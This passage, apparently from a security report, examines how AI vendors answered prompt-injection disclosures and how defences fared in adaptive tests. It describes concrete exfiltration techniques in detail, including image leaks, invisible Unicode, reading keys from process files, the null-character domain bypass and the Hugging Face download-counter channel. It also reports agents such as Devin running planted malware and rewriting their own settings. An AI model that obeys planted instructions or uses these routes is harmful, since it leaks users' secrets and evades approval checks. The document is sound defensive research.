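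Superhuman, an email application, handled a very similar report well. PromptArmor showed that hidden text in one email could make Superhuman's AI send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker. Superhuman allowed images from Google's documents domain, which also hosts Google Forms, and a form will store data sent in a web address. Rehberger had used the same weakness against Google's Bard in 2023. On 12 January, Willison credited Superhuman with treating the flaw as a high-priority incident and fixing it. According to Breached.Company, a security consultant's site, Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features while it worked on fixes and told PromptArmor when to expect them.

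Breached.Company attributes the difference between the two companies to the maturity of their AI security. Maturity probably matters, but Notion's staff fixed the flaw within a day of seeing it. The more obvious difference is that Superhuman's security staff read the report and Notion's did not.

### Antigravity: the "known issue"

Google released Antigravity, a programming tool whose agents write and run code, in November 2025. Google had paid about $2.4 billion to license the code of an earlier tool, Windsurf, and in effect the license brought over several leaks that Rehberger had reported to Windsurf that May. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes finding the same leaks in Antigravity, including the image leak.

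Other researchers noticed at once. According to Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, one who uses the name P1njc70r reported the image leak and said Google had flagged it as "intended behavior". After the first reports, Google published a page listing data theft and code execution through injection as known issues. It said it was working to fix them and would not pay for reports of them. The two answers conflict, because a company doesn't normally fix behaviour it intends. Google's reviewers may have used "intended behavior" as a standard label for closing reports. Rehberger guessed that the launch had caught Google's security team off guard.

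"Known issue" is a better reason than the others, because at least four people or teams found injection flaws in Antigravity within about a week, and Google would have gained nothing by paying each of them for the same leak. But the category was too broad. The AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) reproduces the Deadbits blog's account of a more specific flaw. Under Antigravity's built-in instructions, the model had to strictly follow any message inside a certain pair of tags and never mention it. Antigravity did not remove those tags from web pages, so an attacker could use them too. In the researcher's tests, the attack succeeded every time with the tags and less often without them.

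Google answered a day later that this was intended behaviour and linked to the known issue about images. Closing the image leak would not have fixed the tags, though, and stripping them from outside text would have taken only modest work. The researcher sympathised with Google's wish to treat all such attacks as one risk. That is a reasonable way to decide whom to pay, but using it to decide what to repair could lose details that engineers need.

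The list also discouraged at least one private report. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* explains that the firm did not contact Google before publishing because Google had already acknowledged the risk. PromptArmor had found that the default allowlist for Antigravity's browser included a public service where anyone can record incoming requests. It had also found three other leaks that did not need the browser. Google may well have known that injections could steal data without knowing that the allowlist included this service. A private report would have given Google a chance to remove the service from the allowlist before attackers read about it.

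Listing an issue doesn't commit a company to fixing it by a particular date. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) reported a working image leak in Antigravity on 17 June 2026, almost seven months after Google's list appeared. The agent read instructions hidden in a web page's title, which browsers show only in the tab, and leaked an access key through an image.

Google did accept other reports about Antigravity. According to CyberScoop, the firm Pillar Security reported a flaw on 6 January 2026 that let injected instructions run code even in the tool's Secure Mode. Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty. Google may have accepted this report because the attack broke a protection it had explicitly promised, whereas it had already warned users about the image leak.

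Rehberger's Antigravity tests also returned to a problem he had first reported to Google when its chatbot was still called Bard. Gemini, the model behind Antigravity, reads invisible Unicode characters, which he had used against Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. By November 2025 Google had not addressed this in the model or its API, so every product built on Gemini inherited the behaviour. The characters can hide instructions from a careful user who reads the text first, which is one of the few checks available, though they steal nothing by themselves. In one demonstration Rehberger hid instructions in a work ticket, and Antigravity ran an attacker's commands on the developer's computer.

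### Reports that got no answer

HuggingChat is a chat application from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* describes an image leak that sent a user's financial figures to an attacker after the user added a web page of customer reviews to the chat. PromptArmor reported the leak on 1 December 2025 and published after getting no response. By then the technique was more than two and a half years old. PromptArmor's recommended remedies included a Content Security Policy, which Microsoft had added to Bing Chat in 2023.

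It is hard to tell why a company didn't answer a report. Hugging Face's staff may have ignored the report, or it may never have reached the right person. When PromptArmor published a flaw in Bob, IBM's coding agent, in January 2026, IBM said it could find no record of being notified directly, according to Breached.Company. OpenAI's silence towards Tenable in early 2025 is easier to judge because OpenAI had acknowledged Tenable's report the day it arrived.

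### The case for the companies

A company can argue that a documented risk is the user's choice. Anthropic's documentation warned that someone could trick Claude into sending private data to third parties, and users could turn off network access or choose which domains to allow. Google showed a warning about data theft when people first opened Antigravity. Anyone who wants an agent that reads documents and contacts other services has to accept some risk, and many people will think the risk is worthwhile.

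This argument is persuasive for risks that users can understand and control. It is less persuasive for Claude's uploads, because a user who kept the restrictive default had already made the cautious choice. Rehberger pointed out that people might reasonably assume "Package managers only" was safe. A general warning about agents wouldn't tell them that the setting also allowed uploads to other people's accounts.

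Companies can also argue that no model can be made immune to injection attacks, so if every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, they could never fix them all. Anthropic reports that on one test of these attacks, single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, but 5 to 6% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. New ways to disguise injections also keep appearing. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) covers a technique that keeps malicious instructions encrypted until they are inside an environment the model trusts.

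I find the premise convincing, but it doesn't justify most of these rejections. The researchers wanted Anthropic to check whose account received a file, Notion to wait for approval before saving an edit, and Google to restrict where images could be loaded from. None of them was asking for a model immune to attack. Anthropic now largely agrees and advises developers to contain the agent first, then train it.

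The third argument is about workload. Triage staff receive duplicates, such as Oasis's report about Claude's desktop app, which another researcher had already filed, and reports of attacks that depend on access an attacker would rarely have. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the firm Armadin found a way to take full control of Cowork's sandbox on Windows and remove its network restrictions. Anthropic declined the report after four days because the attacker must already be able to run code on the victim's computer. The reason is standard and fairly good, since such an attacker can often read the user's files without Claude. The flaw could still help an intruder hide inside a trusted program.

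Workload explains the closing of the Claude and Notion reports better than policy does. A reviewer closed one within an hour, and outside reviewers closed the other over the holidays. Both companies reversed the decision after more people reviewed the reports, and neither defended its original answer.

### Why warnings do little for ordinary users

Anthropic told Cowork's users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection" and to avoid giving it access to sensitive files. PromptArmor quoted Willison's comment that it was unfair to expect this of people who don't program. It added that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, where many keep sensitive files.

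Anthropic's later article supports the objection. It says that a non-technical office worker shouldn't be expected to judge the commands an agent runs, and that such users need a boundary that is always on. Even in Claude Code, whose users are mostly developers, people approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

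Paying attention doesn't protect users if a warning comes too late or a permission request doesn't show what the agent will do. Notion's users saw a warning after the data had already been sent. In Odson and Morris's attack on Antigravity, the agent requested permission to generate a "visual debug token" but showed neither the command nor the destination. Antigravity also encourages users to run several agents in the background, so often nobody is watching. A warning can still help an administrator decide whether to allow a product or which folders to connect, but it is a poor substitute for fixing a leak that engineers know how to fix.

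### Which rejections become public

Researchers have more reason to write about a report that a company rejected than about one that led to a quiet fix, so these cases can't show how often companies reject valid reports. They also don't include the weak reports that triage staff correctly rejected, because few people publicise those.

A large part of the sample also came from one firm, PromptArmor, which found the Slack, Notion, Cowork, Superhuman and HuggingChat flaws and one of the Antigravity attacks. It sells a service that monitors the AI products its customers use. That is a reason to be wary of its choice of cases and its very short deadlines, but less so of its technical findings, since Notion and Anthropic both confirmed the flaws it found in their products.

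Anthropic's article describes some reports of a kind that doesn't usually make news. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, the period in which Anthropic closed and then reopened Rehberger's report, the company received three others about Claude Code running or reading a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent.

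## Tests of many coding agents at once, 2025 and 2026

Coding agents are AI products that read a software project, change its files and run commands. Outside researchers ran three projects that each tested several agents in a short time. Rehberger ran the Month of AI Bugs in August 2025, Aonan Guan published "Comment and Control" in April 2026, and Elad Meged of the security firm Novee presented attacks at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. The researchers found the same few mistakes at rival companies. The companies' responses varied more, and several companies fixed an agent without telling people still running an older version.

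An attacker who hijacks a chatbot needs a way to get data out, such as an image. A hijacked coding agent can often just run a command that sends the data. It also tends to have keys to other services, so an attacker can get access to far more than one conversation.

### The Month of AI Bugs

Rehberger published 29 posts that month on about 15 products. His aims, according to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), included holding unresponsive companies to account and getting flaws fixed faster. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists the posts but does not include a count of the fixes. The posts on three products, however, show how much the companies' responses differed.

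| Product | Flaw | Reported | Company's response | State at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chat history leaked through an allowed storage domain | October 2024 | No update despite several inquiries | Unfixed |
| Devin | Planted text led it to run malware | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledged within days, then silence | No fix announced after 120 days |
| Devin | Secrets leaked by command, browser or image | 6 April 2025 | The same | The same |
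| Devin | Private files opened to the internet | 6 April 2025 | The same | The same |
| Amp Code | Secrets leaked through an image | 14 June 2025 | Prompt repair | Fixed |

Two more posts described flaws in Sourcegraph's Amp Code that had already been fixed. Of the seven posts discussed here, three covered fixed flaws. The other four covered flaws for which Rehberger had seen no announced fix and received no answer to his follow-up questions more than 120 days after reporting them. Seven of 29 posts are not enough to establish a rate for the month, and the four about unanswered reports involve only two companies. Flaws in three other products, Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, had CVE numbers, so users of those products at least had a public record to look up.

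Cognition's coding agent, Devin, works largely unsupervised. Rehberger paid $500 for a month's access. In Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, he describes asking Devin to look into a GitHub issue that linked to a "support tool". Devin followed the link, downloaded the program and tried to run it. When the computer refused, Devin gave the file permission to run and tried again, which gave Rehberger remote control of Devin's machine.

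Devin also had a tool for making a draft website visible on the internet. Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* explains how an injection made Devin use this tool to publish the files on its machine. Devin refused at first, but complied when Rehberger split the instructions between two web pages.

Willison thought companies had mostly left flaws unfixed when fixing them would make the tool much less useful. That reasonably explains Devin's unrestricted internet access, since programmers constantly download software. It doesn't explain why Devin's chat page loaded images from any site, a feature a coding agent can easily do without. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* reports that Cognition had apparently switched off link previews for Devin's messages in Slack, which closed a similar leak. Someone at the company therefore probably understood the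 danger.

Testing many products showed that one company's fix rarely protected another company's users. Devin pasted access keys into a stranger's website through a trick that OpenAI had blocked in its browsing agent, Operator, after Rehberger reported it earlier that year. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* notes that he reused an old demonstration page against Amp Code and it worked without changes. He first used the "support tool" trick in October 2024, against Anthropic's Claude Computer Use. Embrace The Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025) records that Anthropic closed his report because its disclaimer already covered the risk. Ten months later, the trick worked on Devin and another agent, OpenHands.

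Several flaws appeared in more than one product:

- Planted text could make GitHub Copilot and Amp Code edit their own settings, after which they ran commands that would normally need the user's approval or that the settings had not allowed.
- Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer leaked data through domain lookups. Claude Code asked for approval before most commands, but Anthropic had pre-approved a few, including some that look up a domain name.
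- Invisible characters could carry instructions into Google's Jules, Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf and Amp Code. Sourcegraph fixed this in Amp Code, presumably in the product itself. Google could therefore have protected Jules without waiting for a change to its Gemini model.

### Comment and Control

Suppose the company that makes Mara's assistant keeps its code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss software. Anyone can file a bug report there, called an issue, or propose a change to the code, called a pull request. A service named GitHub Actions can start a program automatically when either arrives, and the company uses it to run an AI agent that sorts the issues. The agent runs on a temporary computer that also holds the company's keys. A stranger can therefore write instructions in an issue, and an agent with access to those keys will read them without anyone at the company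 asking it to.

Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, first made this attack work on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, an agent that checks pull requests for security flaws. He then tested agents from Google and GitHub with two Johns Hopkins researchers, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong. Guan published the results on 15 April 2026 in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*.

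| Agent | Where the instructions were | Where the keys came out | Company's response | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Comment on the pull request | Rated it 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command, added a warning | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Public comment | Accepted the report | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden part of an issue | File in a pull request | Closed the report, then reopened it | $500 |

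The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* called Google's payment undisclosed, but Guan gives the sum.

The Copilot attack was the hardest. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had added three protections around the model. It removed keys from the environment in which Copilot ran commands, scanned Copilot's work for text that looked like a key, and limited which sites Copilot could contact. Guan found the keys in another program on the same machine. He had Copilot encode them so that the scanner wouldn't recognise them, then save them in a pull request. The network limits didn't prevent this, because Copilot needs access to GitHub to deliver its work.

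GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan replied with the filter's code, which he had extracted from Copilot's program, to prove that GitHub had designed the filter to stop this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid in March. It called the flaw an "architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

GitHub's default settings protected some projects by withholding keys when a pull request came from a stranger's copy of the project, though some owners turn this protection off. The Copilot attack required a person to assign the issue to Copilot, but that person would see only a harmless request. In its documentation, Anthropic now advises users to run its review agent only on trusted pull requests.

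Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reported that none of the three companies had assigned a CVE or published an advisory, even though all three had paid for the report. None answered Lyons's questions. Guan said that some users were still "pinned to a vulnerable version", meaning they had set their projects to keep using one release of the agent, and that they might never learn it was unsafe.

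### A mistake three companies shared

Companies commonly give a program its keys as environment variables, settings that the operating system stores with each running program. When an agent runs a command, it starts a second program. The agent's maker can withhold the keys from that program so that a hijacked command can't print them. But the agent's main program still has them, and on Linux, one program can often read another's variables through a special set of files.

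Guan used this gap against Copilot. Meged later found it in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Microsoft (2026) found a variant in Claude Code Action, Anthropic's general-purpose agent for GitHub. Anthropic had removed the keys from commands and confined the commands to a sandbox, but the agent's file-reading tool ran in the main program, outside the sandbox. An injection could make that tool open the file containing the keys.

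Three companies with experienced engineers made nearly the same mistake of protecting only the commands. This suggests that the mistake is easy to make in this kind of product, rather than a sign of one team's carelessness, and that other makers should look for it. As with the ChatGPT retests, these cases can't show how common the mistake is, because researchers seldom publish attacks that failed.

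Anthropic had some public warning of the flaw Microsoft found in Claude Code Action. After Guan's first report, Anthropic had stopped its review agent from using a command that lists running programs. The fix covered only that command, and Guan wrote on 15 April that an attacker could get the same keys by reading the special files directly. Two weeks later, Microsoft reported that Claude Code Action allowed this. The two agents are separate products, and two weeks is a short time to check one for a problem reported in the other. Anthropic fixed the flaw Microsoft reported in six days by blocking the reading tool from opening the sensitive files.

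Microsoft was the outside researcher in this case, although its subsidiary GitHub had received Guan's report. It began investigating because it had seen people planting instructions in public GitHub projects. In one project, somebody had disguised an attack as a request for a diagnostic feature. The agent added hidden code to a documentation page, and that code would have stolen visitors' login details if the change had gone live. Microsoft believes the attacker was only testing, since the project was a copy of a larger one. By spring 2026, such attempts gave companies a reason to secure these agents apart from researchers' reports.

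Microsoft first let an AI model search for flaws by itself, without access to the agent's code, and after an hour it had found nothing useful. Microsoft's staff then gave the model the code and directed its work, and together they found the attack. Anthropic publishes part of that code, so outside testing is easier than it was with ChatGPT's hidden link check.

Other researchers found different ways to attack the same kinds of agent. According to CyberScoop, the firm Aikido showed Google how text from GitHub could hijack Gemini CLI, and Google fixed the flaw. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that an attacker could use one malicious GitHub issue to take over some public projects that used Claude Code Action. The Hacker News' *Claude Code GitHub Action Flaw Let One Malicious Issue Hijack Repositories* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own project for the action used the vulnerable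 setup, so an attacker could have altered the action and its users would have downloaded the altered version.

### Meged's three attacks on Claude Code

Meged tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the companies' own GitHub projects with the default settings, so the companies couldn't blame customers for setting the agents up badly.

In Claude Code's GitHub Action, Meged found three flaws, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes the sequence:

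1. Anthropic put each command through 23 checks for hidden instructions. The checks treated one option of git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, as harmless text. Git treated the same text as the location of a program to run, so an attacker could run any code.
2. Anthropic took away the agent's general ability to run commands. Meged got secrets out through commands for reading files, which Claude Code approved automatically.
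3. After the next patch, Meged got secrets out through public download counters on Hugging Face.

Anthropic had pre-approved Hugging Face's whole domain for Claude Code's web tool, so programmers could look up AI models there without a permission prompt each time. Anyone can publish a model on the site, which counts each model's downloads. An attacker could publish several models, have Claude request files from some of them, and see which download counts had risen.

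The random 20-character password from the ChatGPT example contains about 103.4 bits, so 104 bits are enough to encode it. An attacker with 104 models could assign one to each bit and have Claude request only the models whose bit is 1, which takes about 52 requests on average. The attacker can then read the password from the counters, even though they don't record the order of the requests. Claude never has to contact a server that the attacker runs.

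This attack was much more awkward than the first, which let an attacker run any code. The patches had made theft harder but hadn't ended it. Rehberger had already exploited similar mistakes by Anthropic in 2025. In August, he leaked data through Claude Code's pre-approved lookup commands, and later that year he uploaded files to his own account through Anthropic's domain, which was on the allowed list. In each case, Anthropic had approved something because programmers normally use it harmlessly, and an attacker found another use for it.

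Anthropic thanks Novee in its advisory of 17 June 2026, which is reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026). The advisory rates the Hugging Face flaw as medium severity (6.5) and lists every version from 0.2.54 up to, but not including, 2.1.163 as affected. Underhill (2026) notes in *Black Hat 2026* that Anthropic assigned this CVE only after issuing several patches. The advisory covers only the Hugging Face channel and doesn't mention the more dangerous flaw that Meged found first.

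### Google's redesign and OpenAI's split workflow

Google made a bigger change. In its advisory of 24 April, which appears in GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), it announced new rules for when Gemini CLI trusts a project's folder if no person is there to approve it. Google warned that this was a breaking change, meaning that some customers' existing setups might stop working. Companies try to avoid such changes because customers complain. The new rules come close to a class-level fix, since they limit what a stranger's project can do however the attacker words the instructions.

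A CVE followed two months later, apparently for the same repair. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) shows that Google reserved the number on 17 June and published the record on 24 June. It describes a malicious settings file that could run code on the host machine before Gemini CLI's sandbox started. Google gave the flaw the maximum score of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists that score under the newest version of CVSS and 7.8 under an older one, so a customer who sorts flaws by the older score would treat this one as less urgent.

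OpenAI's project ran the company's coding agent, Codex, twice on each issue in the same folder, and the second run had more power than the first. An injection in the first run could write instructions into AGENTS.md, a file that Codex reads for guidance, and the second run would then follow them. Rehberger had found a closely related flaw in GitHub Copilot and Amp Code, which could rewrite their own settings. OpenAI separated the two runs and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input.

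Witts reports that the companies have patched all of these flaws. For Codex, OpenAI patched its own project, but ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026) reports that OpenAI released no product update, so other organisations that run Codex in two stages have to separate the stages themselves.

### The Claude Code sandbox fixes

The dispute over silent fixes sharpened in May 2026, when Guan wrote about two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox, which is supposed to let commands contact only the sites on a list.

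The first flaw affected people who had chosen the strictest setting, an empty list of allowed sites. The sandbox then allowed every site instead of none. Anthropic fixed this on 26 November 2025 and issued a CVE for sandbox-runtime, a software library contained in Claude Code, but not for Claude Code itself. Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, reports that Guan asked for a CVE for Claude Code as well. Anthropic refused because "the root cause is in the library".

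That is the usual way to number a flaw in shared code, but it warns users poorly. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* quotes Guan's objection that most Claude Code users don't know the library exists. Lyons says Guan reported the flaw, while SecurityWeek credits a different researcher. SecurityWeek is probably right about who found it first, since Anthropic thanks another GitHub user in its advisory, which is copied in GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*.

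The second flaw affected people whose list contained a pattern, such as any address ending in google.com. An attacker could write an address made up of their own site, an invisible null character and then google.com. The sandbox checked the ending and approved the address, but the operating system stopped reading at the null character and connected to the attacker's site.

Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic on 3 April 2026. It had been there since the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate, saying its own staff had already found the flaw, fixed the library on 27 March and shipped the fix in Claude Code on 31 March. Guan accepted those dates but complained that Anthropic had not published a CVE or an advisory, or mentioned the flaw in the release notes. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the fix was in a public record of code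 changes that "anyone can view".

Anthropic's reply is good evidence that internal staff find serious flaws without outsiders' help, but it is a weak answer to Guan's complaint, because hardly any Claude Code users read the change history of one of its libraries. Users learned of the flaw from Guan and the press. *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, a warning from Thailand's national computer emergency team (ThaiCERT), told people to update Claude Code and cited SecurityWeek's article as its source.

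### The argument over silent fixes

The case for announcing a fix is easiest to make for installed software. Someone who has pinned an old version keeps the flaw until they update, and they need a reason to do so. Many organisations also rely on scanners that check their software against the list of CVEs, and The Next Web points out that these scanners won't flag a flaw that has no CVE number.

A second reason applies even to software that updates itself. An update stops future thefts, but the owner of a stolen key still has to replace it and check whether anyone used it, and will do so only after hearing that it might have leaked. Guan advised anyone who had run the vulnerable sandbox with a pattern in its list, on a machine that held keys, to treat the whole period as a possible leak.

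Companies have a reasonable argument against assigning CVEs to these flaws. Users normally check a CVE to find out which version is safe. If a stranger can always get a model to follow their instructions, no version is safe, and assigning a CVE number would suggest that updating solves the problem. Anthropic took roughly this position on its review agent, which it said "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Services that run on the company's own computers, such as GitHub Copilot Agent, are a different case because their users have nothing to install.

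The argument holds for the model's behaviour but not for most of the repairs in these cases. The companies changed a list of approved sites, a filter on addresses, a tool for reading files and a rule about trusted folders, all of which are ordinary code with version numbers. In its Hugging Face advisory, Anthropic named the first affected version and the first safe one, even though an attacker needed an injection to use the flaw. In one sentence, it also told people with automatic updates that they already had the fix and advised everyone else to update.

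Guan told Lyons that a company may reasonably decide not to issue a CVE, but that an advisory "is a must". An advisory can describe a dangerous setup without listing any version as safe, which avoids the problem of version numbers. Anthropic's warning about untrusted pull requests contains the right information for an advisory, but it is in the documentation, which people mostly read when they install a product. Someone who installed the agent a month earlier would have no reason to look again.

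The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026) makes the harsher criticism that companies call flaws "expected behavior" to leave customers with the problem. Its other example is the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI models to tools. Researchers asked Anthropic to change a design that they estimated put up to 200,000 servers at risk, and Anthropic replied that the protocol was working as intended. Individual tools built on the protocol received ten CVEs. The article is an opinion piece, but the ten CVEs suggest that many developers had not understood the risk they were taking on.

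### Whether practice changed between April and August 2026

Users got more formal notices after April. Google published its Gemini CLI advisory nine days after Guan's article and followed with the CVE in June. Anthropic's Hugging Face advisory also came out in June, as did a CVE for a flaw that Tenable (2026) had reported to Anthropic on 12 February. Because of this flaw, a stranger's pull request could include a settings file that made Claude Code Action run the stranger's program once a trusted user called on the agent. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48540 · Github Actions · Anthropics/Claude-Code-Action* (2026) dates the CVE for this flaw to 10 June.

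Judging by the dates, Guan's publicity explains little of this. Nine days is too short to redesign how a product decides what to trust, so Google must have started earlier, though Guan may have influenced how openly it announced the change. Coding agents had also received CVEs before. Rehberger's August 2025 posts included flaws with CVE numbers in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, eight months before Guan complained that the companies had issued none for the flaws he found.

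Anthropic was inconsistent about which flaws it gave CVE numbers, so customers can't predict which fixes it will announce. Neither of two possible rules fits every case. The first is that Anthropic numbers flaws that outsiders find first. This fits the Hugging Face flaw and the null-character flaw, which staff found and Anthropic didn't announce, but outsiders also found the flaw in the review agent, and it got no number. The second is that Anthropic numbers failures of a sandbox or permission check, but not cases where the model obeyed a stranger. The null-character flaw was a sandbox failure and got no number, while ToolsLib's *Claude Code CVE-2026-39861* describes another escape from Claude Code's sandbox that did.

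Microsoft's choices are easier to explain. The Copilot flaw that received a CVE in 2025 was in software on programmers' own computers, while the agent Guan attacked ran on GitHub's servers. Microsoft had promised in 2024 to assign CVEs to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act, but GitHub had told Guan that his finding posed no significant security risk.

OpenAI's Codex case shows why announcing a flaw can matter more than patching it. OpenAI could repair its own project, but it had no update to send to customers who had built the same two-stage setup. Those customers are protected only if they hear about the flaw and rebuild their workflows. Meged advised them to "read the defaults, not the documentation".

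## Controlled experiments on defences against prompt injection

When Rehberger or Guan steals data from an AI product, the theft shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work or how much a defence would help. To measure that, researchers give an agent a fixed set of tasks, plant instructions in what it reads, and count the successful attacks with and without the defence. Many defences that stop nearly all known attacks have failed these tests once attackers adapted. Newer models resist injection much better than older ones, though determined attackers still get through. AI company staff helped run several of the main experiments, which makes it harder to isolate what outsiders contributed.

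### What a success rate means

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks.

Suppose a tester sends Mara's assistant 1,000 emails with planted instructions, and ten of them get her client's bank details out. The ASR is 1%. That sounds low, but a real attacker can send many emails and needs only one to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

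P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. Even at 0.1% per attempt, the probability is nearly 10%.

Real attempts are seldom independent. An average attack success rate of 1% over 100 tasks could mean that attacks succeed 1% of the time on every task, or that they always succeed on one task and never on the other 99, in which case retrying doesn't help the attacker. For a given average, the formula therefore gives the most that repetition alone can achieve, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better.

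Testers also count how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, because an assistant that refuses to open email can't be hijacked by one but also can't help users with their email.

### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

In 2024 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, released AgentDojo, which became the standard benchmark. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack account, with 97 tasks for an agent and 629 security tests that combine a task with a planted instruction. The team designed it so that others could add new attacks, but most developers of defences have instead used the hand-written attacks that came with it, according to *AutoDojo* (2026), which offers a benchmark with adaptive attacks. A developer can adjust a defence until it blocks every attack on a fixed list without making it much better at blocking other attacks.

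In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. Most of the defences target prompt injection, and the rest target jailbreaks. The team used automated methods that revise an attack after seeing how the defended system responds, and also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. The new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

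One of the 12 defences was Spotlighting, which marks outside text and which Microsoft uses in Copilot. In the team's tests, as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks got past it, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones did. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, the figures were 2% and 96%. Filters that scan text for injections did little better. Google's Model Armor let through more than 90%, and the most resistant filter, PIGuard, let through 71%. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

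These attackers had the advantage of plenty of computing power, and against the filters they could also see the score each filter gave a text for how likely it was to be malicious. A stranger emailing Mara can't see that score, but can often open an account with the same product and practise on it. The team also chose whichever attack seemed most likely to beat each defence, and did not try to measure how much effort a break requires. The results are therefore good evidence that the defences can fail, but are of little use for estimating how often criminals would bother to break them.

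On a subset of the tests, the human participants found a successful attack every time, while one of the automated methods succeeded on 69%. The human result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small open model. When the attacker could revise the attacks, they succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that had done best against fixed attacks, including PIGuard and MetaSecAlign. These success rates are lower than those Nasr and colleagues reported, but the models and attacks differed.

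### The Gray Swan competition

In late 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran a public competition on indirect injection with the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies, with a prize fund of $40,000. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Participants planted text in an email, file or web page that an agent would read. To win, they had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

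The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). They succeeded more often against agents that used tools such as email or shopping services (4.8%) than against coding agents (2.5%). More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attack was weak and could have been due to chance.

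These rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack and see the result before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divided the successes by all the tries. Dividing by the 67,634 attacks they submitted instead gives a success rate of 12.8%. A model with a low rate per attempt can also be vulnerable in many scenarios. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants still attacked it successfully at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

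Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. I think that claim is too strong, because someone with more time, or more to gain than a share of $40,000, could well succeed more often.

The attacks that broke Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, between 44% and 81% of the time, but attacks that broke the weakest models almost never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who practises on the most resistant model can therefore develop attacks that often work on other models. The tests of coding agents had also found the same mistakes at competing companies.

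Gray Swan gives each participating company the attacks on its own models, and the full set to the British and American government institutes. This gives outsiders a regular way to report weaknesses to the companies without arguing with a triage team about scope. Gray Swan had held six rounds by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI company. Reflection is co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for injections against finished agent products, which include safeguards that a test of the bare model leaves out.

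### The newest tests, October and November 2026

In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), researchers tested seven browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The original attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks. When they allowed up to 64 attempts per task, revising the attack each time, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five.

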